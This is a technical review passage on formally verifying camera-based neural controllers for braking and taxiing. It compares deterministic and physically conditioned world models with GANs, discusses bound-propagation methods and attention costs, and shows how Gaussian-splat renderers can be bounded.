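Most of these tools now routinely answer individual questions about the taxiing chain, but they still differ on the larger generators, where four of the eight found counterexamples but proved nothing. A search may find a counterexample by trying many inputs until one fails, whereas a proof has to bound the output for every input. The results for nnenum also fit the choice Cai and colleagues made between their two kinds of composition, since its exact star sets handle the small ReLU network of the taxiing system but not networks with up to 68 million weights.

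Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, which its developer describes as a high-confidence answer but not a sound one. On the generator benchmark, Ladner and colleagues credited it with 19 correct answers and penalised two as wrong. Each error lost it 150 points, so it finished with −110.

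## Deterministic image models without latent variables

Cai and colleagues tightened the analysis around the generator but kept its latent variables, which they held within 0.01 of zero. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables in *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control*. Their world model takes only the state as input and outputs one image. They first posted the work in December 2025 and have revised it several times since. The latest version is *Action-Guided Reachability*, mentioned earlier for its "violating" verdict. The versions differ in their experiments and in their claims about the real system.

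### Why latent variables widen the bounds

A verifier needs a lower and an upper limit for every input. The task determines these limits for a distance or an angle, but an engineer has no comparable basis for choosing the range of a latent variable. This is the basis for the earlier claim that latent boxes must be wide and therefore include images the camera never produces. According to Geng and colleagues, the problem arises because latent variables are meant to make images diverse, while a proof needs a small set of images.

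In the two-pixel camera from earlier, the generator outputs (s + 0.1z, s − 0.1z) with z between −1 and 1. A deterministic model would output (s, s). If s lies in a cell of width w, each pixel ranges over an interval of width w + 0.2 with the generator and w with the deterministic model. Shrinking the cells therefore reduces the interval width toward 0 for the deterministic model, but only toward 0.2 for the generator. The verifier can also split the latent box, but it still has to cover every part.

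Whether the 0.2 is excess depends on the camera. If shadows fall across half the camera's view, the wide interval is correct and the single image leaves the shadows out. Latent variables make proofs harder, but that is a good reason to drop them only if the camera's images don't vary in that way.

Geng and colleagues also used a narrow latent box in their experiments. They limited the latent variables of their comparison cGAN to ±0.05, although these variables are drawn from a standard normal distribution during training. With two latent variables, as in their braking example, only about one draw in 630 falls inside this box.

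### Training on the controller's reactions

To train the world model, Geng and colleagues place the camera at random states and record the image I for each state s, which doesn't require running the controller. The network has three fully connected layers, followed by three layers that enlarge a 12 × 12 grid into a 96 × 96 grey image. Its listed layers have about 31,000 parameters in total, less than a seventh as many as the distilled taxiing generator, although the network outputs 9,216 pixels instead of 128. The last layer clips pixel values with a piecewise-linear function, so the verifier avoids the curved sigmoids that Wu and colleagues had to refine.

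A network with so few inputs can't reproduce every pixel accurately. Most of the image is background that the controller ignores, so the training concentrates on the pixels that affect the action. To find them, a program slides a square patch over the real image, replaces the pixels under it with those of a reference image, and records how much the controller's action changes. Each pixel receives the average change over all the patches that covered it. Rescaling these averages to run from 0 to 1 within each image gives the saliency ψ. The first part of the training objective is a weighted squared error,

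L_rec = (1/N) Σ wᵢ (Îᵢ − Iᵢ)², with wᵢ = w_low + (w_high − w_low) ψᵢ,

where Î is the world model's image and N is the number of pixels.

Suppose that covering the pole in a picture of a cart and pole changes the action by 0.4, covering the cart changes it by 0.1, and covering the sky has no effect. The saliencies are then 1, 0.25 and 0. With weights from 1 to 5 (made-up values), an error at the pole counts five times as much as the same error in the sky.

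The second part, the control-consistency loss, compares the controller's actions on the two images:

L_ctrl = ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖².

Training minimises L_rec + λ L_ctrl, where the constant λ sets the weight of the action term L_ctrl relative to the image term L_rec. The action term can penalise mistakes that barely affect the image term. If the model draws the pole slightly too far to the left, few pixels are wrong, but the controller may push the cart in the wrong direction.

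### From a cell to a verdict

For each starting cell, the tool StarV carries a star set through the world model and the controller to get a range of actions. It bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of splitting the set exactly. A second tool bounds the next state from the range of states and the range of actions, and the result becomes a box for the next step. The sequence of reachable sets is called a reachable tube. Using separate ranges loses the dependence between state and action that Cai and colleagues worked to preserve. But the analysis follows each starting cell separately and never rounds back to the grid, so it avoids the drift that made the one-step braking proof fail.

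The drawback is that the proof covers only a fixed number of steps. The version with the tube experiments used 20 steps of 0.02 s, or ten for the braking car. The car starts at least 6 m from the obstacle at no more than 6.4 m/s, so it travels at most 1.28 m in those 0.2 s, and a proof that it avoids a collision would hold even if it never braked. The study also mentions goal sets, which presumably explain why it counts some of these cells as unsafe. In one version, Geng and colleagues report that verifying the ten braking steps took 13.5 hours.

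The latest version adds a more demanding braking problem with 20 steps of 0.1 s, long enough for a full stop. Its state has four components: distance, speed, brake strength and a constant base deceleration. The last two stand for brake wear and road friction, and the world model doesn't receive them. The car must never collide and must finish no more than 3.5 m from the vehicle ahead. The robustness of a run measures how well it meets this requirement:

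ρ = min(smallest distance during the run, 3.5 m − final distance).

A car that stops 2 m away has ρ = 1.5 m, and one that stops 4 m away has ρ = −0.5 m. For a whole cell, the verifier can compute an interval that contains every possible ρ. If the interval is entirely positive, the cell is safe. If it is entirely negative, every run violates the requirement. If it contains zero, the result is unknown.

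Splitting an unknown cell may settle it, but each cut creates more work, which is wasted if the component being cut hardly affects the result. Action-guided splitting uses the controller's action to direct the cuts. Suppose the action varies by 0.40 over a cell, and halving the position range would reduce this to 0.38, while halving the angle range would reduce it to 0.22. It then makes sense to cut the angle, even if the position range looks larger. On the cart-and-pole task, action-guided splitting reduced the unknown share from 21.88% to 8.18%. Splitting suits deterministic models especially well because a smaller cell always means fewer images.

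### Comparison with a conditional GAN

Geng and colleagues compare their model on four tasks with a conditional GAN of the kind Cai and colleagues used. Three tasks come from Gym, a standard collection of small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), and controlling a swinging rod with a motor (Pendulum). The fourth is braking in the simulator CARLA.

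In the latest version, the world model's image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the cGAN's, depending on the task, and the error in the controller's action was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. The training objectives partly explain these two results, because the world model is trained directly on both errors, whereas a cGAN is trained to make images that a discriminator classifies as real. The robustness intervals were also 1.9 to 69 times narrower, which is stronger evidence because the training objective doesn't measure interval width.

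An earlier version tests the training choices by running the simulated system with its own camera and with each model in the camera's place. The table gives the largest deviation between the resulting trajectories, in the units of each task's state.

| Model in place of the camera | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| World model without the control-consistency loss | 0.0116 | 0.1019 | 0.0717 | 0.008 |
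| World model with it | 0.0047 | 0.0027 | 0.0618 | 0.007 |

The text's claim that removing the latent variables alone shrinks the deviation by one to two orders of magnitude holds only for CartPole. The deviation falls by a factor of five for Pendulum and by a third for braking, and it nearly doubles for MountainCar. Adding the control-consistency loss then reduces MountainCar's deviation to about a thirty-eighth. The latest version of the paper also reports a large effect for MountainCar, with an action error of 0.248 in the ablation (a test that leaves out part of the training) and 0.018 for the full method. Even for CartPole, removing the latent variables may not explain the improvement, because the world model also replaces adversarial training with regression. Testing a cGAN with its latent variables fixed at zero would have helped separate the effects of these two changes.

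The safety verdicts are also evidence of bad images from the cGAN. With the world model, every cell the analysis certified as safe was also safe in simulation, and it certified between 85% and 97% of the safe cells. With the cGAN, a third of the certified MountainCar cells and half of the certified braking cells were unsafe. Loose bounds can't cause these errors, since they only make a verifier certify fewer cells. The cGAN must have generated the wrong images or left out the ones that mattered, which is unsurprising given its narrow latent box.

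### Real trajectories and the proven tubes

The earlier versions also used conformal prediction to bound the gap to the real system statistically. The University of Florida's Safe Autonomous Systems research group says in *New preprint*, its announcement of the work, that removing randomness made the images slightly less picture-perfect but the resulting behaviour more relevant to the real world, and that the group could transfer guarantees to the real image-based system. "Real" here means the simulator with its own images.

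In the tube version, Geng and colleagues run this system from random starting states and record the farthest each run goes outside its tube. They widen all tubes by a margin large enough to contain 95% of the runs, with a small correction for the limited number of runs. A new run from the same distribution of starting states stays inside its widened tube with at least 95% probability.

The table gives the results with star sets. Each entry lists the world model's result first and the cGAN's second, and areas are in thousandths.

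| Task | Area before widening | Real runs inside before widening | Area after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.294 / 0.479 | 44.25% / 5.25% | 2.521 / 1.746 |
| MountainCar | 0.069 / 0.091 | 48.75% / 0.25% | 0.482 / 1.060 |
| Pendulum | 0.313 / 0.676 | 36.50% / 40.25% | 0.703 / 1.824 |
| Braking | 0.145 / 0.145 | 100% / 87.25% | 0.145 / 0.202 |

Before widening, the tubes are sound for the world model, but on three of the four tasks more than half of the real runs leave them at some point. Many may leave by only a tiny distance, because the tubes are very thin, but even a small exit means that the proven bounds do not hold for the real system.

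With star sets, the cGAN's CartPole tube is smaller than the world model's both before and after widening, although Geng and colleagues write that the world model gives consistently tighter tubes under the same method of analysis. They also tried replacing star sets with random sampling, which takes less computation but misses states between the samples. After widening, sampling the world model gave a much smaller CartPole tube (0.223) than star sets did, but larger tubes on the other three tasks. They attribute the loose CartPole bounds to the system's strongly nonlinear motion. A network that predicts trajectories directly, without images, gave an even smaller CartPole tube (0.136), but its tubes for Pendulum and braking were 70 and 471 times as large as the world model's with star sets.

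Another version shows what the margin costs when the aim is to certify cells. The share of safe cells that the analysis could certify fell from 85.2% to 13.0% for CartPole and from 92.9% to 64.6% for Pendulum. It fell only slightly for MountainCar and stayed at 96.9% for braking. CartPole suffers most because small errors grow quickly in that system. A deviation of 0.0047 sounds negligible, but the CartPole cells are only 0.001 wide in angle. (The tube version gives the higher figures as results with widened tubes, while the other version lists the same figures as results without widening, so the lower ones are the safer guide.)

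The latest version leaves transfer to the real system for future work, and its certificates hold only for the loop that includes the world model.

### A model fitted to the controller under test

One objection to the control-consistency loss is that it may train the world model to produce images that give the right action instead of images that match the camera's. Take the two-pixel controller u = −(o₁ + o₂)/2 and a real image (s, s). A world model that outputs (s + 0.3, s − 0.3) is badly wrong in both pixels but produces exactly the right action, so L_ctrl is zero. Only L_rec penalises the pixel errors, and a large λ gives L_rec little relative weight. With λ = 100 and all pixel weights equal to 1, an error of 0.3 in every pixel would lower the total loss if it removed an action error of slightly more than 0.03.

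Geng and colleagues aim for images that lead the controller to the right action, and they say the images need not be realistic or diverse. There is a good case for this, because the image affects the motion only through the action. If the world model's images lead to the right action in every state, the proof gives the right reachable set, even if the images look unrealistic. The trajectory comparison also supports this aim, since the control-consistency loss brought the simulated motion closer to the real motion on all four tasks.

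Training compares the actions only at the sampled states. Between those states, a faithful image gives some reason to expect the right action, much more than a contrived image does. If image fidelity does not matter at all, C(G(s)) is just a fitted function from state to action, which a small network could learn without generating images.

Fitting the world model this way also ties it to one controller. An engineer who finds a counterexample and retrains the controller can't assume that the old world model still suits it, because the new controller may respond to parts of the image that the old one ignored and the world model therefore rendered inaccurately. The same problem arises when comparing two controllers with one world model. Testing a world model with a controller that wasn't used to train it would show how serious the problem is, but the experiments use the same controller for training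 and testing.

### One image for each state

A deterministic model can't represent two different images of the same state. Squared error pulls it towards their average, as it does in a VAE's decoder, so a shadow that falls on either half of the view equally often becomes an even grey. The control-consistency loss doesn't help, because the controller can't produce two actions from one image.

Geng and colleagues describe a trade-off among image diversity, accuracy and ease of verification, and they deliberately give up diversity. Their formal problem defines the camera as a function of the state, so weather and light cannot change the image. That definition suits the Gym tasks, where a program draws the scene from a few numbers and the same state always gives the same image. Good results on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that the method would work with an outdoor camera.

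They acknowledge that their network performs poorly with cluttered backgrounds, several moving objects and large changes in lighting. They suggest training specialised networks for different conditions, or giving the model other interpretable inputs besides the state. These inputs would restore some of the missing variation, and an engineer could still set their limits from measurements.

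## Image models whose latent variables are physical conditions

A world model can show the same state in different light if the light is one of its inputs. Akinwande and colleagues built such a model in September 2026. Its latent variables are physical quantities that the simulator records with every training image, so the latent box is a set of ranges in physical units. An engineer can choose these ranges based on the conditions the car will drive in, such as the height of the sun.

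The appendix documents only one physical latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° (on the horizon) to 90° (overhead) and is used in the colour version of the emergency braking system. Rain, fog and night have no latent variable, and all the training images come from one town in the CARLA simulator. The world models for the taxiing aircraft and for greyscale braking images apparently have no physical latent variable.

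The data come from 240 simulated drives with 13,056 images, and the sun stays at one altitude during each drive. Akinwande and colleagues trained the model on 150 of the drives, which provide about one altitude for every 0.6°. That is plenty for one condition, but 150 drives spread over a grid of four conditions would provide only three or four values of each.

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) sets a harder task, in which a model learns its own latent space and a map must then translate latent points into physical states. Using recorded quantities as latent variables requires no such map, but it limits the model to conditions that someone can record. Recording them is easy in a simulator. For real images, the sun's altitude can be calculated from the time and place, but measuring the density of fog requires an instrument.

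### How the sun enters the image

The model first generates the scene from the state alone. A linear layer turns the state into a 4 × 4 grid with 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers at each point. Three more layers each double the resolution, producing a 32 × 32 grid with eight channels, and a final convolution turns those channels into the three colours.

The latent variables act twice, on the eight channels and on the three colours. Each time, the model rescales and shifts every number h in a channel:

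h′ = (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z).

Here γ and β are linear functions of z that differ between channels but are the same at every position in the image. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) introduced this technique, called FiLM, for networks that answer questions about images. With one latent variable, it needs only 44 of the model's 28,591 parameters. These 44 start at zero, so the sun has no effect on the model's output at the beginning of training.

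Akinwande and colleagues chose this design so that the state would fix the geometry and the latent variables would change only the appearance. The design also limits how the sun can change the image. For a fixed state, the first FiLM step and the convolution give an image of the form I₀ + zI₁, where I₀ and I₁ are fixed pictures. The second step changes the strength and tint of each colour. A shadow in I₁ can therefore fade in or out as the sun rises, but it can't become shorter or move across the road. This limit may hardly matter at 32 × 32 pixels, but it would matter in sharper images.

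Training takes about 30 seconds on one graphics card. It minimises the absolute pixel difference plus a penalty for low structural similarity, a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Unlike the deterministic model of Geng and colleagues, this one is trained without the controller, so it can be used with several controllers. Akinwande and colleagues use it with three perception networks.

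### Bounding the product of state and light

Most of the model's layers are easy for a verifier. Convolutions are weighted sums, and so is batch normalisation after training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists transposed convolution, tanh and multiplication among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports. Akinwande and colleagues avoided layer normalisation because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input, and verifiers bound this division loosely. However, the model ends in a tanh, which is S-shaped like the sigmoid and causes the same looseness at every pixel.

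FiLM adds a product of two varying quantities, the factor m = 1 + γ(z), which depends on the sun, and the number h, which depends on the state. Suppose that m lies in [0.6, 1.4] and h in [1, 3]. Neither m − 0.6 nor h − 1 can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (m − 0.6)(h − 1) ≥ 0 gives the first of these four bounds, and the other combinations of endpoints give the rest:

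mh ≥ m + 0.6h − 0.6,
mh ≥ 3m + 1.4h − 4.2,
mh ≤ m + 1.4h − 1.4,
mh ≤ 3m + 0.6h − 1.8.

Together, the bounds form the McCormick relaxation of the product. In the middle of the ranges, at m = 1 and h = 2, the product is 2 and the bounds allow any value from 1.6 to 2.4. This error of 0.4 is the largest possible, and it equals a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges, 0.8 × 2 / 4.

Plain intervals give the exact range of mh, from 0.6 to 4.2, but don't record how mh depends on h. If a later layer subtracts h, they give [−2.4, 3.2] for mh − h. The first and third McCormick bounds show that mh − h is at least m − 0.4h − 0.6 and at most m + 0.4h − 1.4. It therefore lies between −1.2 and 1.2, which is the true range.

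Splitting also works well on these products, since halving the range of h halves the largest error and halving both ranges divides it by four. In a small enough cell of the state space, the product is almost linear even if the sun can be at any altitude. A verifier can also mix the two lower bounds, or the two upper ones, in any proportion. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes how to tune the proportion for the tightest bound on the final output, because the best proportion for one product may not be best for the whole network.

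### Fidelity on held-out images

Akinwande and colleagues compared their world models with the earlier studies' GANs on images that the world models had not seen in training. RMSE is the root-mean-square pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1, and SSIM is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| System | Image model | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
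| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention layers | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
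| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models score better throughout, but the colour comparison is uneven because the world model received the true sun altitude of each test image, while the GAN's latent variables were fixed at the centre of their range. The world model's RMSE was 38% lower than the GAN's for colour images and 10% lower for grey images, where neither model received information about the light. Other differences between the two systems may also contribute. A fairer test would be to search the GAN's latent box for the image closest to each test image, as Wong and Kolter did for their perturbation sets, or to set the sun to 45° throughout.

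The braking GANs may be at a further disadvantage because their training scenes could differ somewhat from the test scenes. All the test images come from drives that Akinwande and colleagues simulated themselves, and the GANs' training data are unpublished.

In the taxiing comparison, by contrast, the GAN has the advantage, because the released version was trained on the test images. The world model of the same size still has a 21% lower RMSE, which is the best evidence in the table. However, RMSE and structural similarity both favour training by regression, because averaged images have a low error and structural similarity is part of the training objective.

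Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the world model to the camera, and they propose training on real camera images instead of simulated ones as a next step.

### The verification procedure

The procedure addresses the same braking problem that Cai and colleagues studied, with the same 100 × 100 grid and a controller running at 20 Hz. Like the analysis of Geng and colleagues, it follows each starting cell separately, which avoids the drift caused by rounding to the grid. It first applies methods that need little computation, then uses the others only on the remaining cells.

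The program first tries to falsify each cell by simulating 5,000 random starting states and latent values, then running a more targeted search. If a car crashes, the program repeats the run in higher-precision arithmetic. It marks the whole cell as falsified after one confirmed crash, even though some of the cell's states may be safe.

Forward analysis then bounds the images, the braking force and the next state, step by step. If the upper bound on the speed reaches zero before the lower bound on the distance does, the cell is verified. The program tightens these bounds as it computes them by adjusting their free parameters, such as the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU.

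Refinement splits an unresolved cell into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 pieces, all of which must pass. Three difficult cells needed a 12 × 12 split, but otherwise the smallest pieces measure 10 cm by 0.05 m/s. The program can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces another kind of splitting, which encloses a nonlinear law of motion between flat surfaces and cuts the enclosure where it is too loose. The braking car's law of motion is linear, so this matters more for systems like the aircraft.

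Symbolic analysis joins several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues did, which is expensive.

Backward analysis starts from the crash and computes an over-approximation of the states that could lead to it in the remaining time. If the forward set at some intermediate step lies entirely outside this backward set, no car in the cell can crash afterwards, and the program can stop the forward analysis early. For example, the braking car slows by at least 2.53 m/s² even when the controller applies no braking force, so from 6 m/s it stops within about 7.3 m. The proof is complete once forward analysis shows that the car is at least 8 m away and moving no faster than 6 m/s.

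Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, had developed this combination for controllers that receive the state directly. For a model car, it was four to seven times faster than forward analysis alone at proving that the system avoids unsafe states. On an easy problem with a moving cart, it was about three times slower, because computing the backward sets took more time than it saved.

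The program computes its bounds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and checks their signs in 64-bit arithmetic. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the proofs remain sound despite rounding errors in the program.

### The braking results

The procedure resolved every cell of the grey system. For colour images, it left 1,825 cells unresolved, including 1,822 that it had not yet analysed.

| Result | Grey images, cGAN | Colour images, world model |
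|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by tuning the bounds and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Verified in total | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Open | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The new procedure took less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 grey cells that Cai and colleagues had verified, and about 1,030 GPU-hours for the cells they could not resolve. Akinwande and colleagues say the earlier analysis took 374 GPU-hours, but Cai and colleagues report that time for a 10 Hz controller analyzed on a mix of machines. Symbolic analysis decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

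Only the colour result tests physical latent variables, because its proofs hold for every solar altitude from 0° to 90°, even if the altitude changes from one image to the next. The grey result uses the same cGAN as the earlier proofs and still keeps its four latent variables within 0.01 of zero.

Akinwande and colleagues also read the car's deceleration from the released model, which is 2.53 m/s² without braking and 7.93 m/s² with full braking. This helps explain why joining three steps worked so much better than joining two in the earlier analysis. Even without braking, a car loses 0.38 m/s in three steps, more than the height of a cell (0.3 m/s), but it loses only 0.25 m/s in two.

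With the same constants, a car that never brakes rolls about v²/5.06 metres from a speed of v before stopping. By the law of motion, it stops in time from about 3,775 cells, even if it starts in the fastest and nearest state in the cell. These cells are safe with any controller, including one that ignores its images. Backward analysis verified almost the same number of cells in the grey system, 3,774, so it may have needed no information about the images there.

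At the other extreme, full braking from 30 m/s takes about 57 m. Roughly 3,300 cells contain states from which even full braking comes too late. In the remaining 2,900 or so, the controller's reaction to the image can decide the outcome. The procedure settled all of these in the grey system, with proofs for about 2,760, which is a much stronger result than the earlier one.

For colour images, the procedure reportedly resolved over 80% of the state space, but the 1,825 cells still open may make up more than 60% of those whose safety depends on the controller. This assumes that the verified cells already include all those that are safe with any controller. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as hard as they were in the grey system.

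They describe the colour system as previously unverified, but that is true only at 20 Hz. Cai and colleagues had already verified much of a colour version at 10 Hz. Akinwande and colleagues found that the 20 Hz problem with the released colour GAN did not fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre graphics card.

### The cost of attention

For the colour proofs, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the released perception network, which contains an attention layer, with a convolutional one. To measure how much attention hinders verification, they gave three perception networks a budget of 10 GPU-hours each, with the same world model and the same starting block of 100 cells.

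| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Attention roughly doubled the time per cell, from 5 to 11 minutes, in a network of about the same size and accuracy. The large network took almost an hour per cell, so most of its extra time comes from its size. It estimates the distance more than twice as accurately as the network in the colour proofs, so an engineer would probably prefer it in a car. But at this rate, verifying another 1,800 cells would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

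*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first robustness verifier for networks with attention. An attention layer scores how relevant each position in the image is to every other position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average. Computing the scores and taking the average both involve multiplying varying quantities, so both steps need bounds like McCormick's. The softmax also makes every weight depend on every score.

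Suppose a layer averages two values, 10 and 12, and both scores lie between −1 and 1. Each weight is then between 0.12 and 0.88. Because the weights add up to 1, the average must lie between 10.2 and 11.8. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately can only bound the average between about 2.6 and 19.4.

Several newer methods aim to keep more of this dependence. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates the exact minimum and maximum of such a weighted average when each score is known only to lie in its own interval. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) reports tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, two of the bound-propagation methods behind α,β-CROWN, on every attention head it tested, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Tighter bounds on a single head may help less in a closed loop, where the error also depends on the image model and the number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues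 say they need better bounds for attention to verify the released perception network.

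## Bounding the renderer of a 3D scene instead of training a generator

All the image models so far had to learn where things appear in the picture from examples, although the laws of perspective determine this. A renderer, the kind of program that draws video game frames, computes the image from the camera's pose (its position and direction) and a three-dimensional model of the runway. The aircraft's state determines the camera's pose, so a verifier that can bound every pixel over a range of poses needs neither a generator nor latent variables.

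### Camera geometry written out as a network

For a very simple scene, the renderer can itself be a small ReLU network. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) studies an aircraft approaching a runway. Its camera sees the runway's two long edges as lines on an empty background, in a 16 × 16 image whose pixels are either on or off. Santa Cruz and Shoukry calculate the renderer's weights by hand.

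The difficulty is that perspective involves division. A point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears at a distance proportional to x/z from the middle of the image, and no ReLU network computes this exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by the places in the image where the ends of a runway edge appear, instead of by its position and pitch. A pixel is on if the line between these two points, P and Q, crosses one of the pixel's four sides. The line crosses the side AB if P and Q lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line through P and Q. Each of these checks compares the signs of two numbers a and b, and

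|a + b| = |a| + |b|

holds exactly when the signs don't conflict. An absolute value takes two ReLUs. The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, which makes 17,408 per edge for the image.

This network replaces the generator in front of the controller. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cells and calculated how much the controller's command could vary within a cell without bringing the aircraft into one particular unsafe region within two seconds. A verifier then checked the controller against this limit, taking 76 seconds per cell on average, and they report that the controller passed. The limit was generous, though, because it let the command, a pitch rate, differ by up to 1.1 radians per second (about 63° per second) from the command at the centre of the cell.

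The perspective in this model is exact, but the model contains only two lines and no sensor noise. Adding curved markings or more pixels makes the network larger. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) handles richer scenes made of triangular meshes. According to *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the mesh method finds the range of colours and depths that each triangle can contribute to a pixel, then merges the triangles by depth into an interval image, which has a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The method allows the camera to move but not turn.

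### What a Gaussian splat scene is

Li and colleagues replace the mesh with Gaussian splats, which a program can learn from photographs of a place. Each splat is a fuzzy, semi-transparent blob, represented by a three-dimensional Gaussian with a centre m, a 3 × 3 covariance matrix that gives its size, shape and orientation, an opacity o between 0 and 1, and a colour c. A toy bulldozer takes about 57,000 splats and a garden about 524,000.

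To draw a pixel, the renderer first expresses each centre in the camera's coordinates,

m′ = R(m − t),

where t is the camera's position and R its rotation. The third component of m′ is the depth d. Dividing the other two components by d and multiplying by the focal length gives the blob's position p in the image, and a similar projection flattens its covariance to a 2 × 2 matrix Σ. At a pixel with position u, the blob then has the effective opacity

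a = o · exp(−½ (u − p)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − p)),

which is highest at the centre of the blob and fades outwards. Finally, the renderer sorts the blobs by depth and blends them. Each contributes its colour times its effective opacity, times the share of light that the blobs in front let through:

pixel = Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ ∏ⱼ (1 − aⱼ), with j running over the blobs in front of i.

*QuantileGS* (2026), a study of rendering errors, describes how colour in standard splat scenes also varies with the viewing direction. Li and colleagues give each blob one fixed colour, so a patch of wet runway cannot glint from one angle and look dark from another.

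The program, AbstractSplat, takes a range of poses and computes an "abstract image", a set of images with bounds on every pixel. For most of the steps it uses CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN. Changing coordinates and projecting are smooth operations that CROWN can bound above and below by linear functions of the pose. Inverting Σ and sorting needed new methods.

### One pixel and two blobs

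A single row of pixels is enough to follow the calculation, because each blob then has a variance instead of a matrix. Let the focal length be 100 pixels. Two white blobs lie straight ahead of the camera, one at 10 m with opacity 0.8 and one at 11 m with opacity 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of two pixels in the image. The middle pixel has the value

0.8 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.9.

If the camera can move sideways by up to 0.1 m, the nearer blob shifts by up to 100 × 0.1/10 = 1 pixel, so its effective opacity at the middle pixel can fall to 0.8 · exp(−1/8) = 0.71. The farther blob shifts by up to 0.91 pixels, and its effective opacity can fall to 0.45. At either end of the camera's range the pixel's value is 0.84, so its true range is 0.84 to 0.90. Plain intervals give 0.80 to 0.95, because the nearer opacity occurs twice in the formula and each occurrence is bounded separately. Linear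 bounds keep some of the dependence between the two occurrences, but the looseness that remains accumulates over thousands of blobs per pixel.

Sorting causes a different problem. Suppose the camera instead moves forwards or backwards by up to 1 m. Both blobs stay centred on the middle pixel, and the value is 0.9 throughout. The depths, however, range over [9, 11] and [10, 12]. These intervals overlap, so an analysis that bounds each depth separately cannot tell which blob is in front. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) work through this case in a follow-up study, also titled *Abstract Rendering*. If either blob may come first, the opacity in each place of the sorted list lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The bounds on the pixel are then

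0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2,

and the upper one is brighter than white. The sorted list allows the same blob to count twice.

AbstractSplat avoids sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs. It multiplies the contribution of blob i by 1 − aⱼ · [dᵢ > dⱼ] for every other blob j, where the bracket is 1 if j is in front and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pose, this gives the same colour as sorting. Over a range of poses, the verifier can bound the difference dᵢ − dⱼ as a whole. In the example, the difference is always 1 m because the camera's movement cancels out, so the result is exactly 0.9.

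Pairwise comparison helps less if two blobs can actually swap depth order, for instance because the camera turns. In the example, plain intervals on the two brackets would then give 0.5 to 1.3, which is worse than sorting. Splitting the range of poses where the depths are equal fixes this. In a test by Li and colleagues with three coloured blobs and a camera that could move by 0.3 in each direction, the upper bound on the red value of one pixel was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest value they found by sampling poses was 0.574.

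### Inverting an uncertain matrix

The usual formula for the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix divides by the determinant, which is close to zero for a long, thin blob. A small uncertainty in the matrix then becomes a large one in the inverse. In an example from the bulldozer scene, the entries of Σ were known to within about 1%, but the first entry of the inverse ranged from 37.9 to 51.9.

Li and colleagues replace most of the division with a series. They choose a reference matrix Σ₀ in the middle of the range, invert it once, and write

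Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ (I + Δ + Δ² + …), with Δ = (Σ₀ − Σ) Σ₀⁻¹.

The series needs only additions and multiplications, which bound propagation handles more tightly than division. If the program stops after the k-th power, the error is at most

‖Σ₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖),

and it adds this margin to the bounds. In the row of pixels, a variance between 3.6 and 4.4 with a reference of 4 makes Δ at most 0.1 in size, so stopping after Δ² leaves an error of no more than 0.0003. By default, the program goes up to the eighth power. The series converges only if ‖Δ‖ is below 1, and otherwise the program divides the range of poses and tries again.

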